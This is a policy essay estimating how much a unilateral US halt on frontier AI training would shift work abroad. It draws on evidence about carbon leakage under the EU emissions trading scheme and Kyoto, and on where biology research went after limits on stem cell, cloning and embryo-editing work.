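No government has banned frontier training, so the best available test is a rough calculation. Suppose the United States stopped large training runs on its own soil for two years, and its companies tried to continue abroad. In 2024, countries other than the US and China had about 10% of the world's advanced AI chips, and OpenAI alone was using at least that much by the end of 2025. If one developer rented a quarter of those chips, it would have at most a quarter of its former compute. It would then reach each new level at least six and a half months late, by IFP's conversion.

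Moving would add to the delay. If finding sites, securing chips and restarting the work took another six months, the developer would be about a year behind its old schedule. The ban would then delay the frontier by one year instead of the intended two, a leakage rate of 50%. China's estimated catch-up time is also about a year, so the relocated American company and a Chinese competitor working at full pace would reach new capabilities at about the same time. Relocation would change who led but would not speed up the frontier much. It would speed up the frontier more if China also stopped, or advanced slowly on its own.

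The foreign share of chips has probably changed since 2024, and the Gulf projects will increase it. A developer that had already built abroad before the ban could lose much less than six and a half months. The longer a government debated such a ban, the more time companies would have to prepare.

But Washington could close the offshore route. Most of the chips would be American, and a US government determined enough to ban training at home could refuse export licences to companies that trained abroad, or apply the ban to American companies wherever their computers were. At present, though, the November 2026 limits on chips going to South-east Asia and Brazil largely exempt buyers with headquarters in the US. That exemption makes sense for keeping chips away from China, but under a ban on domestic training it would give the companies the ban was meant to stop an obvious way around it.

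## What carbon leakage and pollution havens show

Estimates of how much AI work would move abroad under a ban rest on assumptions, but the effects of climate policy can be observed. Some governments have made companies pay for emitting carbon dioxide while others have not, and economists have studied whether emissions moved to the countries without a charge.

Carbon leakage is the increase in emissions elsewhere caused by a climate policy that cuts emissions at home. The leakage rate is that increase divided by the cut at home. Suppose a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 million tonnes, but foreign steelworks take some of its steelmakers' customers and emit 20 million tonnes more. The leakage rate is 20%, and world emissions fall by 80 million tonnes. If the foreign steelworks were dirtier and emitted 110 million tonnes more, the rate would be 110% and the tax would increase world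 emissions. The rate could also be negative, for example −5% if the tax led engineers to invent a cleaner furnace that foreign companies adopted, and emissions abroad fell by 5 million tonnes.

The pollution haven hypothesis is the broader claim that dirty industries move to the countries with the laxest rules. Economists distinguish it from the weaker pollution haven effect, in which strict rules push some production abroad but don't outweigh all the other factors that determine where factories go. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, trace the effect to work by Copeland and Taylor and by Levinson and Taylor. If trade were free and frictionless, countries with weak rules would specialise in carbon-intensive goods and sell them back to stricter countries. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, sum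 up this research as showing that environmental rules affect trade and where companies locate. This finding supports the effect, but the hypothesis would need much stronger evidence.

### How emissions move

Companies that pay for their carbon emissions have higher costs than foreign rivals that don't, so they may lose customers to those rivals. This is the competitiveness channel. Over time, companies may also keep their existing plants but build new ones abroad, which economists call investment leakage.

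When a large group of countries burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. This energy channel of carbon leakage doesn't require any factory to move. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) reports that economists generally consider it the largest leakage channel in models of the world economy.

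Negative leakage can happen through technology, as with the cleaner furnace, or inside a single company. A multinational whose European costs rise may shift production to its plants elsewhere, which raises emissions there. It may also raise its prices and sell less everywhere, which lowers them. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues show that the net effect on emissions there depends on which response is stronger and, in their model, can also depend on the level of the carbon price. A low price causes a little leakage, a higher one makes investment in cleaner technology worthwhile for all the company's plants, and a very high one drives so much production out of Europe that the investment no longer pays.

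Relocation can also lead to more relocation. In the theoretical model in Martiradonna (2026), *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation*, factories make a place more attractive to other factories, so a small initial difference between two places can grow. The model does not estimate how often this happens.

### What the models predicted

Branger and Quirion combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies published between 2004 and 2012. Without measures against leakage, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. Leakage falls as more countries limit emissions, because production has fewer places to move to. Based on the pattern across studies, they predict a rate of 17% if Europe acts alone and 10% if China and most industrialised countries act too, though the margins of error overlap.

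In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) found a higher average of 27% across a different set of 25 studies, with results from −8% to 90%. They reviewed more models of single industries or energy markets, which gave leakage rates 17 percentage points higher than models of the whole economy. Branger and Quirion had found that such models gave rates six points lower. Because the averages depend so much on which studies are included, neither is a good forecast for any particular policy.

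### What happened in Europe

The EU's emissions trading system, launched in 2005, covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gases. It caps the emissions of large power stations and factories and lets companies trade permits to emit. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tracked where 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them covered by the scheme, produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014. Multinationals should be the quickest to shift production, because they already own plants elsewhere. If those in the scheme had done so, Europe's share of their emissions would have fallen faster than at multinationals outside it, but it didn't. The companies in the scheme cut their European emissions by about 9%, and the researchers calculate that leakage could explain at most about 14% of that cut.

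Their other results make the 14% ceiling look less firm. In tonnes, the companies' emissions outside Europe rose by 5% to 20% of the European cut, depending on the sample. These estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but they don't rule out a rate above 14% either. The study looks only inside each company, so it leaves out any business that European companies lost to foreign rivals. The carbon price was also low, falling from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013. The authors reasonably limit their conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices".

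*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) found leakage from Europe to Africa. It estimated emissions around almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of multinationals from 2010 to 2019. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries grew about 2.4% more than around German-owned ones. European carbon prices had a larger effect in African countries with weaker environmental rules, as the pollution haven effect predicts. Multinationals also invested less in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed about the same. But the 2.4% difference isn't a leakage rate, which would require comparing the tonnes added in Africa with the tonnes saved in Europe.

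Chen and colleagues pooled the better studies of emissions trading worldwide. The studies measured different things, so the effect sizes in this table can't be compared across rows. An interval that includes zero means the studies found no clear effect.

| Where leakage might appear | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
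| Electricity trade between American states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions moved within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only investment shows a clear effect. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe a study of German multinationals in which the extra foreign investment came from a small group of companies that could move more easily because they had little capital tied up in plant.

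Leakage doesn't seem to require a high carbon price. China's regional pilot schemes had an average price of only about $5 a tonne, but regulated companies still shifted emissions to sister companies outside the schemes and invested elsewhere. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, companies cut emissions at plants the rules didn't cover as well as at those they did. Chen and colleagues conclude that differences between countries matter a great deal.

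### What happened under Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for most rich countries and none for developing ones. Aichele and Felbermayr calculated the carbon emitted in making the goods that 40 countries traded between 1995 and 2007. Countries with limits imported about 8% more of this carbon from countries without limits than they would have otherwise. Aichele and Felbermayr found leakage in at least five of 12 industries, including metals and paper.

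To turn this into a leakage rate, they also needed to know how much Kyoto had cut emissions at home, which is much less certain. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, they put the rate at about 40% using their median estimate of the domestic cut and 12% using the highest plausible one. In a later paper, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) estimated that Kyoto had reduced emissions in committed countries by about 7% but had "at best no effect" on world emissions, which is close to a claim of complete leakage.

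The Kyoto estimates are fragile. Most committed countries ratified the treaty around 2002, shortly after China joined the World Trade Organization and its exports surged. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* re-examined the data and found leakage of slightly more than 4% of the carbon in traded goods. That figure has a different denominator from the 12% and 40%, so they are not directly comparable. The paper also shows that the original result depended heavily on Eastern European countries, whose economies changed greatly in this period for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

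### Why forecasts tend to exceed what economists observe

Economists modelled stronger policies than governments adopted. In 61% of the estimates that Branger and Quirion collected, the modelled cut in emissions was 20%. The EU issued too many permits in the early years of its emissions trading scheme and gave many away free to vulnerable industries. Many companies could also pass the cost on to customers, and energy was a small part of most companies' costs.

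Models of the whole economy include the energy channel, but studies of trade or of one company's factories can't detect the extra petrol that drivers on another continent use when the world oil price falls. Recessions and changes in electricity prices also affect trade more than a low carbon price does, so a small amount of leakage is easy to miss. The lack of observed leakage is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks.

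Some errors make estimates of leakage too low. Many models assume that capital can't move between countries, so they omit investment leakage, the type with the clearest evidence. Forecasters have probably overestimated the effect of modest carbon prices on trade in goods, but the evidence doesn't show that they overestimated total leakage.

### Free permits and border levies

The EU's oldest remedy for leakage is to give free permits to industries that the European Commission considers at risk. A company with free permits can still profit by cutting emissions and selling the permits it no longer needs, but it doesn't have to buy as many to stay open. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no leakage in these industries. That could mean the free permits worked or the companies would have stayed without them.

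A border levy charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. The EU's version charges the difference between its own carbon price and the price in the country of origin, according to *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*, by Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues. Emissions from foreign factories are hard to measure, so the levy covers only five industries and accepts standard figures instead of actual ones. A foreign producer gains little from cutting its emissions if the levy on its goods is based on a standard figure.

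The levy takes effect only in 2026, so most of what economists know about such levies comes from models. Branger and Quirion estimate that a levy reduces the leakage rate by about six percentage points, and Chen and colleagues estimate about eight. The models also suggest that a levy on all goods would reduce leakage by about 11 points more than one limited to heavy industry. A narrow levy can shift leakage along the supply chain, for example if it taxes imported steel but not imported machines made of steel. ICAP, a forum of governments with emissions trading systems, advises them to consider such effects on manufacturers and on substitutes the levy doesn't cover. Border levies don't affect the energy channel, because buyers who export nothing to Europe can still get cheaper oil.

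### The same channels in AI

A developer under a brake could lose customers faster than a steelmaker does, because a business can switch to another AI model over the internet, often within days. Steel and cement are heavy, and foreign producers need spare capacity before they can replace a supplier. Electricity is a closer parallel because it also travels by wire, and Chen and colleagues cite a modelling study that estimated leakage from California's scheme at 45%.

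Losing customers to foreign rivals affects the AI frontier less than it affects carbon emissions, though. A foreign steelworks emits more carbon as soon as it fills a new order, but a rival AI company must spend its new revenue on chips and research before that revenue advances the frontier.

Chips are to AI what fuel is to carbon leakage. If American companies stopped training for several years, they would need fewer chips, and prices would fall for everyone still allowed to buy. The leader has so much more compute than its followers that even a small share of its chips would help them a lot. On the AI Futures Project's figures for 2024, a tenth of America's chips would increase China's compute by half. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, that increase is worth nearly two months of progress.

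This channel is easier to block in AI than in climate policy. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and the United States already requires licences to sell them to China, whereas fuel has many producers and intermediaries. Chen and colleagues recommend limiting the supply of fossil fuels alongside carbon prices, and export controls would serve much the same purpose in an AI halt. Chipmakers might also respond to lower prices by making fewer chips, leaving fewer for followers.

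Investment leakage is the most worrying parallel for anyone planning a long brake. A blast furnace can tie a steelmaker to one place for decades. Data centres also need expensive buildings and power connections, but developers replace their chips every few years and can put the next ones somewhere else. A long or widely expected brake would therefore probably first affect where companies build new data centres, as with the Gulf projects. As in Martiradonna's model, the clustering of researchers around San Francisco makes it hard for the first ones to leave, but if enough of them settled elsewhere, they might stay after the brake ended.

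Followers' dependence on the leader resembles negative leakage because a brake in one country slows work in others, but the causes differ. A carbon price cuts emissions abroad when it leads to inventions that spread, whereas a halt slows followers because the leader stops producing research and models for them to copy. A better parallel to the cleaner furnace would be a safety method that companies developed during a slowdown and rivals adopted because it was cheap. Such a method would make AI safer without changing when the frontier arrives.

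A border levy for AI might tax or exclude models from developers that hadn't complied with the brake. It would protect the slowed companies' home market, but a foreign developer could still advance the frontier and sell elsewhere. Governments would also have a harder measurement problem than the EU's, because they would have to find out how a foreign company had trained its model.

### World emissions and the first developer to arrive

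Climate harm depends on total emissions, wherever factories emit them, whereas the date of a new AI capability depends only on whoever gets there first. The work of most followers therefore does not affect that date.

Suppose a leader halts for 12 months. One follower could catch up in six months and another in 24, and both would then advance at the leader's old pace. The nearer follower would reach each new capability six months late instead of 12, so the leakage rate would be 50%. That rate would stay the same if only the distant follower joined the halt, but it would drop to zero if the nearer one joined, because the leader would resume before the distant follower caught up. In climate policy, either country joining would reduce leakage roughly in proportion to the extra emissions it would otherwise have produced. Studies showing that larger coalitions leak less therefore give little guidance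 on AI unless the coalition includes the nearest follower.

Leakage also varies more with the length of an AI brake than with the size of a carbon cut. In one model that Branger and Quirion discuss, leakage rises only from 15% to 21% as Europe's target rises from a 10% cut in emissions to a 30% cut. In the earlier example of a follower 12 months from catching up, lengthening the halt from six months to ten years raised leakage from 0% to 90%, so the 14% average for climate policy is no guide to leakage from AI brakes.

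In the delay formula, the AI leakage rate can't fall below zero. Followers' dependence on the leader can prevent leakage, but it can't make the delay longer than the halt. Carbon leakage can be negative, because a carbon price can reduce global emissions by more than the cut at home.

The European evidence supports the claim that small extra costs on AI companies, such as those of California's SB 53, need not drive work away. In China's pilot schemes, however, companies that already operated on both sides of a boundary moved work across it at very low carbon prices. American AI companies could do the same if one state limited training, since many already have data centres in several states.

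Climate studies also count against the claim that acting alone achieves nothing. Few forecasts of leakage reach 100%, and most are far below it, although Aichele and Felbermayr's work on Kyoto shows that near-complete leakage is a serious possibility. But a carbon price only makes an activity more expensive, and a company that would pay €24 a tonne to stay in Europe might still leave if a moratorium would otherwise force it to close.

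Governments also have different motives in AI than in carbon emissions. Extra emissions abroad are a by-product of making steel or burning cheap fuel, and no country is trying to emit the most carbon. But a government might fund frontier AI at a loss because it wants to lead, and a pause by the current leader could make that easier. Evidence about how companies respond to carbon costs therefore can't show how Beijing would respond to a pause.

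## Where research went after bans on stem cells, cloning and gene editing

Limits on biology research are closer to a country stopping AI development than a carbon price is, because a carbon price lets companies continue if they pay. Governments have banned some biology research or refused to fund it, while scientists elsewhere could carry on. However, the biologists needed far less money and equipment than AI developers do.

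### The American limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. The company Geron funded the work because Congress did not allow federal money for research that destroyed embryos. The cells grow into a line, a colony that keeps dividing and that laboratories can share.

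On 9 August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not for making new lines or using any made later. Researchers could still use private or state money if they kept that work separate from their federal projects, often in another laboratory. Bush's policy was a much weaker brake than a ban, and it gave the field its first clear route to federal money. Scientists had expected more, though, because the Clinton administration had planned to fund work on new lines that others derived privately. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

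Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy reduced American research. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the American and foreign papers that cited them each year until 2007. They did the same for about 50 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, which also emerged from American laboratories in 1998 but faced no restrictions. The American share of research was already falling in most sciences, so they used the RNA interference papers to subtract that trend.

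American output was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 there was no longer a detectable shortfall. The 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 and then returned to normal.

### Why the studies disagree

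Other researchers' conclusions range from "falling behind" to "no effect". Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) read 1,392 articles for *An international gap in human ES cell research* and found 132 published by the end of 2004 that had used or derived human embryonic stem cells. Of the papers from 2002 to 2004 that they ranked by journal, 32 were wholly American, 53 wholly foreign and 23 joint. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average.

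Three later studies compared the American share of stem cell papers with the American share of papers on RNA interference. Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, counted papers that cited Thomson's discovery. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, and Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, each searched a database for stem cell papers.

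| Study | Period | US share, human embryonic stem cells | US share, RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 1998–2006 | 36% | 47% |
| Moon and Cho | 2002–2005 | 30% | 39% |
| Moon and Cho | 2006–2008 | 31% | 34% |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1999–2010 | 34% | 34% |

The studies disagree partly because they define the field differently, as many papers that cite Thomson did not use human cells. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from timing. The shortfall is largest in studies that end early and disappears in the one that covers the whole decade, where the later years dominate the count because the field had grown much larger. An early loss followed by a recovery fits all of them reasonably well, but the recovery may not have lasted. DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues (2012), in *The Race Is On*, found American publication slowing again relative to other countries between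 2008 and 2010, while Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, found that the American contribution remained high and unchanged throughout the decade.

The loss was also concentrated in the work that Bush had refused to fund. According to Moon and Cho, the American share of papers on deriving new stem cell lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while the American share of papers on turning stem cells into other cell types rose. Britain and China each gained almost 17 percentage points in derivation. But there were very few derivation papers. The percentages fit a count of two American papers out of eight before the policy and five out of 36 after it, so the number of American papers may have grown while the number from the rest of the world grew much faster.

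### Did the whole field slow down?

The American share could have fallen because Americans did less or because foreigners did more, and only the first would have slowed the field. Furman and colleagues estimated how stem cell papers fared against RNA interference papers everywhere, and then the additional difference for American papers. The general estimate was indistinguishable from no change. They describe it as worldwide output, but it mainly reflects foreign work because American papers have their own term. Foreign researchers seem to have kept the pace expected without the American policy, and did not visibly speed up to fill the gap.

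In that case the policy did temporarily slow the field. Before 2001 the American and foreign counts were about equal, so an American shortfall of 59% would have left worldwide output roughly 30% below its expected level in 2002 and 2003. But the field was growing fast, and Owen-Smith and McCormick report that publication rates nearly tripled in 2003 and 2004. If that means tripling every year, a 30% shortfall put the world about four months behind. If it means tripling over the two years, the delay was about eight months. Either delay would be useful to someone who wants time, but it took an American shortfall of more than half to produce it.

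This is a rough estimate of volume, which is a poor guide to when any particular discovery was made. Sixteen starting papers is also a small sample, and RNA interference may have been useful to more laboratories. Center for American Progress' *Minding the Stem Cell Gap* argued at the time that the policy slowed research abroad too, by steering money worldwide towards older, contaminated lines and making collaboration harder. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article, claimed instead that the limits had increased funding worldwide by mobilising states, industry and donors. The publication data don't clearly support either claim.

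Followers depended on the leader in stem cell research, as they do in AI. Two thirds of the papers that Owen-Smith and McCormick found used stem cell lines from Wisconsin, and only 14% used or derived lines outside the federal list. American policy left the Wisconsin lines available to everyone. If Washington had stopped Wisconsin from sharing them, foreign researchers would probably have lost a good deal of time too, much as Chinese developers would if American companies withdrew their models.

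### Few scientists left, and money replaced money

Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, was widely cited as evidence of a brain drain. In April 2001 the National Institutes of Health told him it had suspended consideration of his grant application, at a time when he had an offer from Cambridge. In July, three weeks before Bush announced his stem cell policy, Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reported that he was leaving, so uncertainty about the policy was enough to make him go. Hunter's *UK to open stem cell center* reports that Britain later put him in charge of a new £16.5 million stem cell centre.

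Hardly anyone followed him. Pedersen, interviewed in Cambridge for *A refreshing change of climate* (Manier, 2007), described a "brain trickle." He had taken a pay cut of about 50% and was competing for recruits with Harvard and universities in California. He thought the larger loss was invisible, because young researchers who found the field too uncertain had chosen another one. Established scientists could also cut back their work in the field without moving. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, quoted in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, said he was limiting his effort in the field.

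Foreign employers tried to recruit American stem cell researchers. Aaron Levine surveyed 378 of them and 1,029 other American medical researchers, and found that the stem cell researchers were 5.3 times as likely to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year (Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*). But an offer doesn't show that a researcher left, and many of the job offers to stem cell researchers came from California.

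The place that gained most, California, is inside the United States. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which promised about $300 million a year for ten years for stem cell research. Vaughan (2012) credits the outcry over Pedersen's departure with helping the campaign. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine 2006) lists four other states that had pledged money by October 2006. Vakili and colleagues report that states provided $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research in 2007. Federal spending on it had been about $24 million in 2005. Publications rose sharply in the states that had funded the work early and fell in those that never did.

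The recovery began in 2004, when little state money had arrived, so state money cannot explain its start. Furman and colleagues point to private donors, who had the Harvard Stem Cell Institute running by 2004, and to foreign partners. Even so, rich universities took about three years to raise the money and build separate laboratories.

Outside the United States, Israel and Singapore gained the most for their size. Levine found that Singapore's share of stem cell papers was 8.8 times its share of comparable biomedical research, and Israel's was 6.5 times. American restraint did not cause all of this gain, since both governments had long allowed and paid for the work, and Israeli scientists had collaborated with Thomson from the beginning. Vakili and colleagues put Britain's share at 8%, compared with 6% in related fields.

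Countries with legal or cultural constraints on the research, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, produced 11% of stem cell papers but 25–28% of papers in related fields. The gap was far smaller for the United States, which restricted only federal funding. This suggests that restricting research holds back a country's researchers more than restricting one funder does. Frontier AI companies have no federal grants to lose, so an American brake on AI would have to restrict the work itself.

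### Why nobody took up human cloning

In reproductive cloning, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult's cell and implants the resulting embryo in a womb. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many governments then banned the procedure in humans, but many others did not, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. If research always moved to the most permissive place, we would expect someone to have cloned a person long ago.

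Nobody has shown that they cloned a human baby. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never let outsiders test her. The procedure was dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. A doctor who tried to clone a person risked losing a licence and a career. Few people wanted a cloned child, because infertile couples had better options, and no government stood to gain from the first one. Companies did use the same technique to clone pets and livestock, which had customers and caused less outrage.

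Cloning embryos for medical research was different because scientists hoped to make stem cells that matched each patient. South Korea saw a chance to lead while American researchers lacked federal support. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University claimed to have derived stem cells from cloned human embryos, including 11 lines matched to patients. The government made him a national hero. According to Moon and Cho, his claims caused a stir among American scientists, who took them as a sign of how much restrictive policies were setting them back. In January 2006 the university's investigators concluded that he had fabricated the results, and the journal *Science* retracted both papers.

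Americans had therefore worried for almost two years, until the investigators reported, that they had been overtaken, when they had not. Hwang had used more than 2,000 human eggs and plenty of public money, which few American teams could have done, without producing a single cloned stem cell line. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon produced the first confirmed one in 2013, without federal money. Claims that a Chinese model has caught up deserve similar caution, though they are easier to check because anyone can test a released model.

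In 2006 and 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan, one of the countries with restrictions, found how to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic ones without using an embryo. This gave researchers another way to make patient-matched cells and removed much of the reason to clone embryos. The restrictions therefore delayed patient-matched cells for less time than they delayed embryo cloning.

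### Edited babies and the clinic in Mexico

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. He had trained in the United States, where Congress had effectively blocked such pregnancies by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider applications. But he was a Chinese scientist working at home, where the rules already forbade what he did but carried weak penalties. His case is better evidence of how little the work required than of research moving abroad. He needed only a small team, a fertility clinic's equipment and gene-editing materials that any laboratory could order.

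The case also shows that a permissive country can tighten its rules quickly. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. From 2021, China's criminal law made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific offence. Beijing acted against him even though he had put China first in the field, a lead that offered it little benefit and put its reputation at risk.

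Mitochondrial replacement did move abroad. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a few genes of their own, and faults in those genes can kill a child. Doctors can avoid this by moving the mother's nuclear material into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The FDA required permission for such work, and John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, did not have it. In 2015 his team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico, where a boy was born in April 2016. Zhang said of Mexico that "there are no rules". The transfer was the only step moved to Mexico, and it required just one doctor, one patient and one frozen embryo.

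Britain's Parliament legalised the technique in 2015, and a team in Newcastle reported eight healthy babies in July 2025. An unregulated clinic had achieved the first birth years before this regulated programme, which produced the careful evidence about safety.

Since 2025 several American start-ups have tried to revive embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong. The press reported in November 2025 that it had looked at places that would allow the procedure, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would do safety research first, and neither it nor its rivals had announced a pregnancy. Scientific societies had called for a ten-year international moratorium in May 2025. If one of these companies goes ahead, it will test whether rich private backers can sustain the work despite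 the condemnation that has held since 2018.

### When work moved, and whether AI is similar

| Case | Equipment and staff | Who would pay | Shared condemnation | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | Ordinary laboratories, small teams | States, donors, foreign governments | Weak | Mostly the source of money |
| Reproductive cloning | Fertility clinic, but many eggs | Almost nobody | Very strong | Nothing confirmed |
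| Mitochondrial replacement | Fertility clinic | Patients and private clinics | Divided | The final step |
| Embryo editing | Fertility clinic | Private investors since 2025 | Strong | Nothing confirmed so far |
| Frontier AI | Tens of thousands of chips or more | Investors and governments | Weak | No ban yet to test it |

Cheap equipment made it possible for research to move in each of the biology cases, but it doesn't explain why only some of it did, because cloning and mitochondrial replacement need much the same clinic. Money and condemnation explain the difference better. On both counts, frontier AI looks more like the work that moved. Investors already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and it has met nothing like the revulsion that greeted cloned or edited babies. Condemnation also worked in medicine partly because doctors need licences and scientists need journals to accept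 their papers, whereas AI companies need neither to sell their products.

Governments' motives support the same conclusion. No country thought a cloned baby would make it richer or safer, but the US and Chinese governments both expect AI to do so. A pause that only one of them believed in would be more like the stem cell limits, which other governments treated as an opportunity, than the taboo on cloning.

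AI differs most from these fields in the equipment it needs. California's ten-year stem cell programme was to cost $3 billion, less than OpenAI spent on exploratory compute in 2024. A start-up could not take a frontier training run to Mexico as Zhang took an embryo, and a developer that tried to move abroad would need chips that the United States can refuse to license. Staff are less of an obstacle, since DeepSeek has worked near the frontier with a small fraction of Anthropic's headcount.

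By contrast, much research on methods needs only a few chips, as Barnett found, and a university department could do it. This work would probably continue in other laboratories with other funding, as stem cell research did, and its results would spread through papers to anyone with the chips to use them. A brake on large training runs could therefore let better methods accumulate, which would help both the halted companies and any follower that had kept its chips running.
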